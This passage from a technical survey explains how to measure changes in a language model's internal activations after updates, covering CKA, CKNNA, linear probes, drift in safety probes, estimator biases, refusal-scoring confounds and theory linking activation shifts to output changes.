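CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment) is a compromise between the two. It keeps CKA's dot products but counts only pairs of neighbors. Let $K$ and $L$ be the two models' centered tables of dot products, and let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if input $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of input $i$ in both models and 0 otherwise. As Shenfeld and colleagues write it,

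$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKNNA becomes ordinary CKA when every pair counts as neighbors. When $k$ is small, the score depends on which pairs the denominator includes. The denominator here includes only the neighbors that the two models share, so a model that kept one neighbor in ten could still score 1 if the dot products for those pairs stayed the same. In the formula of Huh and colleagues, each factor of the denominator includes all of one model's neighbors, which lowers the score when neighbors are lost. CKNNA scores in two papers may therefore measure different quantities.

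Huh and colleagues found a clearer trend in the agreement between language models and vision models as they reduced $k$. This supports using local measures to compare very different models. It is only indirect evidence for comparing an updated model with its own base, since the two usually share most of their structure.

### Linear probes

Neither CKA nor neighbor overlap indicates which information an update affected. For that, researchers train a linear probe, a method that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared to placing thermometers throughout a network. They record a layer's activations for labeled inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

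$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w\cdot h(x) + b\big)$$

is close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the other. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers then score the probe on inputs that they held back from its training.

A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes, not how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio put probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent near the end of the network. Later layers present information about the image in a form that a linear classifier can use, but they cannot contain more of it than the pixels do. So if a probe does worse after an update, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

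A probe used on an updated model can be fixed, keeping the weights it learned from the base model, or retrained on the updated model's activations. An activation shift $\delta(x)$ changes a fixed probe's score, before $\sigma$ is applied, by exactly $w\cdot\delta(x)$, so the probe responds only to movement along $w$. Its accuracy shows whether the information is still available in the old direction. Apart from errors in training, a retrained probe shows whether the information is available along any direction in the layer.

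Testing a fixed probe shows whether a monitor built on the base model still works after an update, while retraining the probe helps determine whether the update destroyed information. A fixed probe can fail while a retrained one succeeds, so a failing monitor alone is poor evidence of lost information.

### One example through every measure

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four comparison inputs have the base activations $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Each coordinate represents a different feature, with the first distinguishing the first two inputs from each other and the second distinguishing the last two. The average activation is zero, the variances are 2 and 0.5, and every input has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41 from the base distribution.

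Edit A erases the second coordinate, so the third and fourth inputs both land on $(0,0)$. Edit B rotates everything by 90 degrees, which sends $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(-1,0)$. Edit C multiplies the second coordinate by 4. The measures give these results, averaged over the four inputs where an average applies:

| Measure | Edit A: erase | Edit B: rotate | Edit C: stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
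| Centroid shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean L1 shift | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mean L2 shift | 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Cosine similarity | undefined for two inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis length of the shift | 0.71 | 2.37 | 2.12 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the base distribution (1.41 before) | 0.71 | 1.77 | 3.54 |
| CKA | 0.97 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, $k=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed probe for the second feature | chance | chance | perfect |
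| Retrained probe for the second feature | chance | perfect | perfect |

Edit A is the only edit that destroys information, but by most of these measures it is the mildest. It has the smallest mean L2 shift of the three, and its centroid shift and mean PCA distance are both 0 because the two altered inputs move in opposite directions. The shift of each altered input has a Mahalanobis length of 1.41, so that measure does detect the movement. But the distance of those inputs from the base distribution falls from 1.41 to 0, so a detector of unusual activations would rate them as more normal than before, even though they are now indistinguishable at this layer.

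The CKA of 0.97 comes from the table of dot products. In the base model, four entries have size 4, four have size 1 and the rest are 0. Edit A removes only the entries of size 1, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{64}{\sqrt{68}\times 8} \approx 0.97.$$

If the first feature is larger, so that the first two inputs start at $(10,0)$ and $(-10,0)$, edit A still erases the second feature completely, but CKA rises to $40{,}000/(\sqrt{40{,}004}\times 200)$, or 0.99995. This rounds to 1.000 at the three decimals papers usually report. CKA can therefore stay close to 1 after an edit erases a feature completely, if that feature accounts for little of the variance. If edit A had instead erased the first coordinate in the original example, CKA would have been 0.24.

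Neighbor overlap also fails to detect edit A. The third and fourth inputs were already each other's nearest neighbors, and they still are after the edit moves them to the same point. (The first two inputs each have a tie for nearest neighbor before and after the edit. The result in the table is for ties broken the same way both times.) CKNNA with $k=3$, which counts all three other inputs as neighbors, gives 0.97, as CKA does. With many more inputs, erasing a coordinate would usually change some neighbors, so overlap would be more likely to detect the loss.

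Edit B has the largest mean L2 shift, yet it preserves every relation among the inputs. A retrained probe classifies the second feature perfectly using the first axis. The fixed probe still uses the second coordinate, which is now 0 for both inputs it should separate, so it does no better than chance.

Whether edit B harms the model depends on the next layer. If the update also rotated that layer's weights to match, the model's outputs would stay the same. Otherwise, the next layer would receive the features along the wrong directions and could produce very different results. CKA at this layer and the accuracy of the retrained probe are both 1 in either case.

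A smaller rotation can leave even the fixed probe's accuracy unchanged. If edit B had rotated the activations by 30 degrees, $(0,1)$ would have moved to $(-0.5, 0.87)$, which is still on the correct side of the probe's boundary. The mean L2 shift would have been 0.78, larger than that of edit A, but both probes would have kept perfect accuracy.

Edit C, which stretches the second coordinate, produces the opposite error in CKA. The stretch loses no information, and both probes remain perfect, but CKA falls to 0.47 and every input gets a new nearest neighbor. Ranking the three edits by CKA would make the harmless stretch look worst and the erasure look minor. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, stays at 1.

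In this table, only the retrained probe separates the edit that destroyed information from the two that did not. It does so because it was trained to predict the second feature, and a probe for the first feature would score perfectly after edit A. Probes can identify a loss precisely, but only if someone has labels for the lost information and thinks to test for it, whereas displacement and structural measures need neither.

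### Erasure and drift in trained models

Real updates produce cases like both edit A and edit B. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied small language models together with systems that describe their activations in words. In one experiment, training pushed each activation toward a version rebuilt from its own description. Details that the description left out disappeared from the activations. Retrained probes also lost accuracy, so the details had not simply moved to another direction. The model's perplexity stayed the same, so this standard behavioral measure missed the internal loss.

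Dingeto's other case was drift, in which fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Dingeto then fitted an affine map, a linear transformation plus a constant shift, from the new activations back to the old ones. This required both models' activations on the same inputs but no labels. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone undid only about half of the drift. The rest involved uneven stretching, as in edit C, so real drift can lower CKA even when the information remains.

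Drift also seems to be the more common problem after ordinary fine-tuning. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models to detect content such as harmful prompts and personal information, then applied the same probes after various updates to the models. The probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, but in only about 2 percent after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Retraining the probes, tested in 42 cases, recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance.

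Duan tried a linear map, fitted without labels, on 111 failing cases, and it repaired all of them. The standard for a repair was lenient, since a case had to recover only half of the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. The retrained probes are stronger evidence that the information survived, though only for the four broad categories Duan tested.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less trouble with fixed probes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe requests, then applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test set changed by between $-0.011$ and $+0.027$. A 30-degree rotation with no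 other change, as in the smaller version of edit B, leaves 87 percent of the original separation. In the reasoning models, the probes kept somewhat more of the separation than expected from the angles, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the probe's score.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because much of the difference between their results may come from what their probes detect. Both used XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words. Duan's probe for those prompts was the most stable of the four, with a large drop in only 8 percent of cases across all updates, compared with 57 percent for the probe that detected personal information. A large rotation is a poor reason to assume that any particular probe has failed.

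A retrained probe can lose accuracy because the model erased information or because the information became harder for a linear classifier to learn, so its decline does not measure how much the model erased. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give this warning in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They gave models prompts that paired several names with words, then trained probes to identify the word belonging to one name. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the retrained probe's fell to 0.792. These results do not establish that erasure caused 0.072 of the fixed probe's loss and drift caused the other 0.078.

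A retrained probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In the final version of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe identified the correct word in 95 percent of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing among the words in the prompt. An update could therefore damage the model's answers without lowering a probe's accuracy.

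The measured change also depends on which token positions are probed. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how further training changed the way six model families handle information about a text's authorship. Probes trained on the base models still worked on the tokens of the text but did less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Retrained probes also did worse there in four of the six families on at least one collection of texts.

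## What distorts the measurements

An internal measure and a benchmark can disagree because an update changed a model's activations without changing its answers, or because one of the measurements is wrong. For example, CKA can give two unrelated sets of activations a similarity score of 0.85 when computed on too few inputs, and a poorly trained probe can miss information that a better one detects.

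### Too few inputs

The ordinary estimate of CKA is too high when a layer has many neurons and the researcher has few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate score for unrelated random data. For two layers with $P$ neurons each and $N$ inputs, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

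With 4,096 neurons and 750 inputs, the expected score is 0.85, even though the two sets of activations are unrelated. It falls to 0.29 with 10,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000.

The error comes from the diagonal of each table of dot products, which holds each input's dot product with itself. In a wide layer, unrelated activations are nearly perpendicular, so the diagonal entries are much larger than the rest. This makes the two models' tables look alike whatever the inputs were.

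The debiased estimator sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centering to match. If $K$ is a model's table with zeros on the diagonal, each other entry becomes

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{\sum_l K_{il}}{N-2} - \frac{\sum_k K_{kj}}{N-2} + \frac{\sum_{k,l} K_{kl}}{(N-1)(N-2)}.$$

Debiased CKA is the cosine similarity between the two adjusted tables. For unrelated data it averages about 0, and it can be slightly negative.

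Murphy and colleagues compared an image classifier's activations with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images. When they shuffled the scans so that each was paired with the wrong image, ordinary CKA barely fell, while debiased CKA dropped to about zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports the same check with 25,000 inputs, where debiased CKA for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054.

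The formula for random data assumes equal variance in every direction. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the bias depends on the effective number of dimensions, $D = (\sum_k\lambda_k)^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, not on $P$. With $D = 100$ and 750 inputs, unrelated data would score about 0.12. When researchers compare an updated model with its base, the bias mainly makes changes look smaller, because it raises low scores toward those of models that barely changed.

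Debiasing corrects the average error but not the random variation between samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable results. Neighbor overlap has a smaller bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the average overlap for unrelated data is $k/(N-1)$, however many neurons the layer has.

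Recording only some of the neurons to save memory can instead make similar representations look different. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives a formula by which two perfectly matching representations with an effective dimension of 100 would get a similarity score of only about 0.5 if a researcher sampled 100 neurons from each.

### Outliers

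A single unusual input can bring CKA close to zero. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when one activation moves further and further away while all the others stay in place. If $x$ is that activation's original position relative to the average, CKA approaches

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{\text{average squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

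With 750 inputs, $D = 100$ and an $x$ of typical length, the limit is 0.013. The other 749 activations have not moved.

One test used the activations of 10,000 images in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. Moving one image's activation brought CKA between the original and altered sets close to zero, but only when it was moved very far. Moving a whole class of images had the same effect at a much shorter distance. The direction was chosen to keep the classes separable, so the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90 percent accuracy.

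Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its own layers, including pictures of a Christmas tree and a sword. Its accuracy, originally 85.9 percent, stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. This shows that such changes are possible, but not that ordinary fine-tuning causes them, and they acknowledge that many applications may never produce them. CKNNA, an alternative to CKA, can also be distorted. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), strong perturbations of just 2 percent of the inputs drove both measures toward zero.

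Language models naturally have outlier activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, but around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such extreme values, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers. CKA at those layers therefore mostly measures whether those few directions changed.

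A single extreme value can also dominate cosine similarity. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 1,536 has a value of 8,000 and the rest have a value of 1. If an update reverses the sign of all the others, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.99995. Repeating the calculation without the most extreme inputs and neurons shows how much a result depends on them.

### Comparison inputs and token positions

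The same update can look large or small depending on the inputs used to measure it. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured neighbor overlap with the original model. Overlap fell by 67 percent on images from the fine-tuning data but by 29 percent on general-purpose images. The 29 percent figure is closer to a measure of unintended change, since the update was meant to affect the fine-tuning images.

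Averaging activations over tokens makes the measured similarity depend on the length of the text. In most language models, the activations at a layer share a direction. Averaging $n$ tokens preserves the component along that direction but shrinks the part specific to each token by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) showed that the cosine similarity between two averaged activations therefore rises with length, even for unrelated texts. In four code models, differences in length explained 52 to 75 percent of the variation in how similar other programming languages appeared to Python.

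Mitra and Kumar compared different texts, but text length can also distort a comparison between two models on the same text. If an update moves each token's activation by 10 units in an independent direction, the average activation over 25 tokens moves by about 2 units and the average over 100 tokens by about 1. A forget set of long passages could then appear less affected than a retain set of short questions, even though each token's activation moved equally far in both.

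### Layers and the size of each update

Fine-tuning usually changes activations most near the output, so a large shift there is weak evidence of anything unusual. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured this pattern in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa recorded activations for 290 inputs at seven depths and compared them using CKA and Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance is the distance left between two sets of activations after centering both, scaling them to the same overall size, and rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. It is 0 for a perfect match and at most $\sqrt{2}$.

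Billa fitted a straight line to the change at the seven depths. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods, the slope was positive, meaning more change toward the output. This could happen only because training makes larger updates to the later layers. Billa therefore trained five of the models again, rescaling the updates after every step so that each layer's weights changed by 0.1 percent of their overall size.

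The slope stayed clearly positive in 12 of 20 combinations of model and training task, and fell to about zero or below in the other 8. Part of the difference came from how the layers are built. Each Transformer layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In sequential models the feed-forward step receives the result of the attention step, while in parallel models both steps receive the same input. The slope survived in 10 of 12 cases for sequential models but in only 2 of 8 for parallel ones. These are the slopes for ordinary next-token training, including two larger models that Billa added:

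| Model | Type of layer | Standard training | Equal-sized updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The larger models show the reverse order, so layer type alone does not determine it. The control also has side effects. Six of the eight failures involved contrastive training, which teaches a model to give two versions of a text similar activations. Billa suggests that this training gives the early layers of some models almost no signal, so enlarging their updates mostly adds noise. Even a slope that remains under the control does not prove that the later layers are special. Each layer receives the changes made by all earlier layers, so shifts can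 build up toward the output even when all the updates are the same size.

The choice of measure also affects where the change appears to be. In GPT-2 medium after ordinary next-token training, the final layer accounts for 62 percent of the total change across the seven depths by Procrustes distance, but more than 98 percent by CKA. Much of the gap arises because $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so the modest changes in the middle layers add almost nothing to the total.

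Which of two updates appears to change a model more can depend on the layer measured. A quarter of the way through GPT-2 medium, next-token training changed activations slightly more than a form of contrastive training did (0.045 against 0.033 by Procrustes distance). At the final layer, it changed them less (0.795 against 1.12). Researchers could therefore choose the layer that suits their conclusion after seeing the results. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the highest of many similarity scores rises with the number of layer pairs compared, even for unrelated models. Similarly, a researcher who tries 32 layers and reports only the one whose distances best predict lost accuracy will overstate how well they predict it. Choosing the layer on one group of models and testing it on another avoids this.

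### Weak probes

A probe's accuracy depends on the activations and on how the researcher trained the probe. Tonmoy showed this alongside the study's main experiment, which compared updates that moved activations by similar amounts. The test used E5-base-v2, a model that turns text into vectors for search, and Banking77, a set of customer questions sorted by topic.

A probe trained on 2,000 questions, with a fixed penalty on large weights, scored 63.5 percent. A probe trained on 10,000 questions, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation (trying several values on held-out data), scored 92.05 percent. The vectors were identical, so the entire 28.5-point gap came from the probes. Tonmoy changed both the amount of data and the penalty, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

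As Tonmoy fine-tuned the model, the weak probe's accuracy rose by 14.6 points, while the strong probe's stayed at about 93 percent. The weak probe may have improved because fine-tuning spread the vectors out, which makes them easier to separate with small weights. If so, an update that packed the vectors closer together could make the model appear to have lost information when it hadn't. Retraining a probe after an update is informative only if the probe has enough data and a suitable penalty both times.

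### Errors in behavioral scores

Test scores can be just as misleading, often because there are too few prompts. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests before an update and 85 afterward. If 8 refusals became answers and 3 answers became refusals, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23 percent of the time. A real drop of five percentage points would be a serious loss of safety, but 100 prompts are too few to tell whether this drop is real.

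Noisy harm scores also make internal measures look like worse predictors than they are. If sampling noise accounts for half of the variance in measured harm across a group of models, even an internal measure that predicted true harm perfectly would correlate with measured harm at only about 0.71.

A test that is too easy can hide damage. Billa removed information about negation from BERT's activations and tested whether the model could still fill in words such as "not" and "never". BERT's accuracy before the removal was 96.3 percent, which Billa judged too high for the test to detect a drop.

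Researchers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so an update that changes a model's style can change its apparent refusal rate. "That isn't something I'll help with" might count as compliance, and "I'm sorry to hear that" followed by full instructions might count as a refusal. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) supplemented string matching with LlamaGuard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and with blind ratings by three people. The raters' agreement was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so human ratings are a useful check on automatic scoring but also contain some error.

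A change of format can look like lost ability. Suppose a scoring program accepts only single-letter answers, and an update makes the model write out its answers in full. On a 1,000-question test, the number of correct answers falls from 700 to 600, but the program could not read 120 of the new answers. The model got 68 percent of the other 880 right. If it did equally well on the unreadable ones, most of the ten-point loss is a formatting problem. The format change may still matter to users, but an internal measure that shows little lost knowledge would be correct. Reporting unreadable answers separately prevents this confusion.

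### Controls for a sound comparison

The simplest control is to compare the base model with itself. The activation shift should be zero and CKA should be 1, but running the same inputs in different batches or at different numerical precision can cause small differences. Test scores vary more if the model samples its answers at random. A change after an update has to exceed this variation to count as evidence.

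Researchers should also repeat the update with different random seeds, which change the order of the training data, among other things. Across three seeds, Billa's slope for one kind of contrastive training on Pythia-160m averaged 0.424, with a standard deviation of 0.136. For BERT-base on its original training task, the standard deviation was only 0.008. A single run would have been reliable for BERT-base but not for Pythia-160m.

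Random perturbations help separate the effect of what a model learned from the effect of disturbing its weights. Tonmoy replaced a trained LoRA update with a random one of the same rank and the same size in each layer. Neighbor overlap with the base model was 0.97 after the random update and 0.60 after the trained one. Updates of equal size in the weights can therefore move activations by very different amounts, so a study has to state whether it matched the size of the weight change or the movement of activations. Matching the movement of activations usually requires a much larger random change to the weights.

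Repeating a measurement on several sets of inputs shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of inputs. Tonmoy compared seven versions of E5-base-v2, including the original, on search queries, medical passages and Wikipedia paragraphs. For one version, CKA with the original was 0.81, 0.74 and 0.83 on the three sets, but the order of the seven versions was almost the same on all three, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Rankings within a study may therefore be fairly robust to the choice of inputs, while raw values from studies with different inputs are not comparable.

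Every estimate needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. For a correlation between an internal measure and harm, the researcher has to redraw the models as well, because a thousand prompts do not make up for having only six models. Repeated inputs also distort structural measures. Copies of the same input are nearest neighbors in both models, and they put large matching entries back into both tables of dot products, which raises even debiased CKA. Drawing smaller subsets without repeats avoids this, but the researcher then has to adjust the interval for the smaller sample.

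## Theory: when an internal change must affect outputs

Internal and behavioral measures can disagree even when both are accurate, because some activation shifts strongly affect a model's later computations and others barely do. At the last layer, simple algebra shows which shifts affect the output.

### The last layer

A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Leaving normalization aside, the logits are $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the last activation and the output matrix $W$ has one row per token. If an update leaves $W$ unchanged, an activation shift $\delta$ changes the logits by exactly

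$$\Delta z = W\delta.$$

Each token's logit changes by the dot product of its row with the shift. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with rows $(2, 0.001)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and the activation is $(0.5, 0)$. The logits are 1 and $-1$, which gives the first token a probability of 0.88. A shift of $(0, 50)$ raises that probability only to 0.89. A shift of $(-0.6, 0)$ lowers it to 0.40 and flips the answer, although its L2 length is about 80 times smaller.

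In general, the shortest shift that makes the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ equal has length $(z_a - z_b)/\|w_a - w_b\|$, where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the logits and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. For fixed rows, the smaller token $a$'s lead, the smaller the shift needed to change the answer.

Trained models have directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found about a dozen among the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. Some neurons write almost entirely into these directions but still affect the output through normalization. The model divides the activation by its standard deviation before applying the output matrix, so a large shift in one of these directions shrinks all the logits together.

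If such a shift halved the logits in the example, the first token's probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.73, but that token would remain the top answer. Accuracy would stay the same, while output KL and perplexity would change. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation because it found that the mechanism was absent from versions of GPT-2 without normalization.

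### Similar outputs, different activations

If two models give identical probabilities on every input, their last-layer activations must be related by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations and the differences between rows of the unembedding matrix each span the whole space. But CKA can still be low if the map stretches some directions more than others.

The guarantee fails when the two models' probabilities are close but not equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by constructing two models. In the first, each activation is closer in direction to its correct token's row than to any other row. The second rearranges the rows and moves each cluster of activations along with its token's row. As all the rows get longer, both models put almost all their probability on the same tokens,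 so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. Yet for some rearrangements, no linear map relates the two sets of activations.

KL can miss such differences because it gives little weight to improbable tokens. A follow-up by the same group, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows that the distance between two models' logits does limit how far their activations can be from a linear match. KL limits that distance only if every probability is at least some $\tau$, and then only by

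$$\text{squared logit distance} \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000 and the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL of 0.001 then permits a squared logit distance of about 23,000.

They also trained image classifiers to imitate a teacher model on pictures of birds. Classifiers trained to minimize KL identified the species well, but linear probes on their activations could barely recover attributes such as crest color. One version trained to match logits came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on those attributes. The classifiers trained on logits also had lower KL, so the two groups were not compared at equal KL. An updated model starts from its base model's weights, which probably makes such extreme rearrangements less likely.

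### Sensitivity in the middle layers

A shift in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers before it reaches the output matrix. For small shifts, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the effect on output KL:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

The Jacobian $J$ measures how much each coordinate of the last activation changes per unit change in the middle layer. $H$ is the covariance of the output matrix's rows, weighted by the current token probabilities. $G$ weights a direction by how strongly the output responds to changes along it, unlike Mahalanobis distance, which weights a direction by how little activations normally vary along it.

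The approximation is accurate for small shifts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested it in 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, across 11 models. The measured KL was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000. Picozzi also used $G$ to predict how much output disturbance a better choice of steering direction would avoid. As the interventions grew, the measured amount avoided fell from 92 to 76 percent of the prediction.

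Few directions seem to matter for any one prediction. Wang and colleagues estimated the effective number of sensitive directions at 2 to 17 percent of the total in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, the estimate was below 0.2 percent, or about 8 directions out of 4,096. The larger models required an approximation that kept only 50 directions, so their estimates could not have exceeded 1.2 percent. About 4 percent of the length of a random shift would lie within those 8 directions. The sensitive directions also depend on the input, so a shift that is harmless for one prompt may matter for another.

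Perturbation experiments also find that the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that middle-layer activations are robust to small perturbations, more so in some directions than in others. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee found that replacing activations with imperfect reconstructions changed the model's outputs, measured by KL divergence, more than random shifts of the same L2 length did. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the reconstruction errors were not unusually damaging compared with more realistic perturbations, so random shifts may be unusually harmless.

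All these results assume that the later layers stay the same, but fine-tuning usually changes them too. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the computation from a middle layer to the logits before and after the update. The total change in the logits is exactly

$$g_1(h_1) - g_0(h_0) = \big[g_0(h_1) - g_0(h_0)\big] + \big[g_1(h_1) - g_0(h_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the activation shift on the old layers, and the second is the effect of changing those layers. The two can cancel, as when an update rotates the activations and adjusts the next layer to match. The second can be large even when the activation shift is zero. Measuring activations at one middle layer gives no information about the second bracket.

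### What a Lipschitz bound can guarantee

A Lipschitz bound also covers large shifts. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving its input by any distance moves its output by at most $K$ times that distance. If the later layers stay the same and have constants $K_1,\dots,K_n$ (counting the output matrix as a layer), then

$$\|\Delta z\| \le K_1K_2\cdots K_n\,\|\delta\|.$$

The top token cannot change as long as $\|\Delta z\|$ is less than its lead divided by $\sqrt2$. For a lead of 2, that limit is 1.41. But with 20 later layers that each have a constant of 1.5, the product is about 3,300, so the guarantee covers only shifts shorter than about 0.0004. (Standard attention layers have no finite constant over all possible inputs, so the bound also requires a limit on the size of the activations.)

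Much longer shifts may not change the output at all. The bound assumes that every layer stretches the shift as much as it can, which would require the shift to leave each layer in the direction that the next one stretches most. A small bound rules out a large change in the output, but the output may barely change even when the bound is large. Ranking updates by the bound gives the same order as ranking them by L2 distance, because the constants are the same for every update.

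### Updates near the output and updates everywhere

Xu and colleagues use a related argument to explain why some unlearned models regain lost accuracy after brief relearning while others do not. They treat unlearning as adding a matrix $E_i$ to the weights $W_i$ of each layer in a feed-forward network. The change in the output is then roughly

$$\tilde f(x)-f(x) \approx \sum_i (W_L\cdots E_i\cdots W_1)x + \sum_{i<j}(W_L\cdots E_j\cdots E_i\cdots W_1)x + \cdots$$

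The first sum contains the effect of changing each layer alone, the second contains the joint effects of changing two layers, and so on.

Changing a layer cannot affect the activations before it. If unlearning altered only the output matrix, every activation would stay the same and CKA would be 1 at every layer, yet accuracy could fall to zero. Even a small change could do this, since moving a token's row by 0.01 can change its logit by 2 when the activation has a norm of 200. The model would still compute everything it needed for the right answer, so a small repair near the output could restore its accuracy.

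When an update changes many layers, the joint effects of those changes can be larger than their separate effects. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) bounds the change in a fine-tuned network's output with a similar sum, which has one term for each of the $2^L-1$ combinations of changed layers. Suppose an update changes each layer's weights in a 32-layer network by 1 percent of their norm. Relative to the product of the original norms, the sum is at most 0.38, of which single-layer terms contribute 0.32. With changes of 10 percent, the limit rises to 20.1, of which single-layer terms contribute only 3.2.

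This makes the explanation plausible, but the calculation gives upper limits, and the terms can cancel. The expansion also treats the network as nearly linear and leaves out attention, normalization and the residual connections that add each layer's input to its output. Xu and colleagues' formulas for the internal measures give only orders of magnitude. For CKA, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = 1 - O\big(\|\Delta K\|/\|K\|\big),$$

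where $K$ is the table of dot products among inputs. If $\Delta K$ is 10 percent as large as $K$ and unrelated to it, CKA falls by only about 0.005, far less than the 0.1 that the ratio might suggest.

A more basic gap is that the expansion does not describe relearning. The size of a change does not determine how hard it is to reverse, since a small change can erase a feature and a large one can preserve every feature. The argument explains how accuracy could collapse while useful features survive, but we cannot use it to predict which unlearned models will recover.

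### The fine-tuning spillover theorem

Another approach is to start from the training examples and determine whether learning them must change the outputs for other inputs. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call such changes spillover and prove a lower bound on the amount of spillover under certain conditions.

For each input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that records how the model's output responds to a small change in each weight. (This differs from the earlier $J$, which described changes in activations.) The rows of these matrices for the fine-tuning examples span the tangent space, the set of weight directions in which gradient descent initially moves. Tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$, measures how much movement in those directions affects a separate population of inputs:

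$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\|J_xv\|^2,$$

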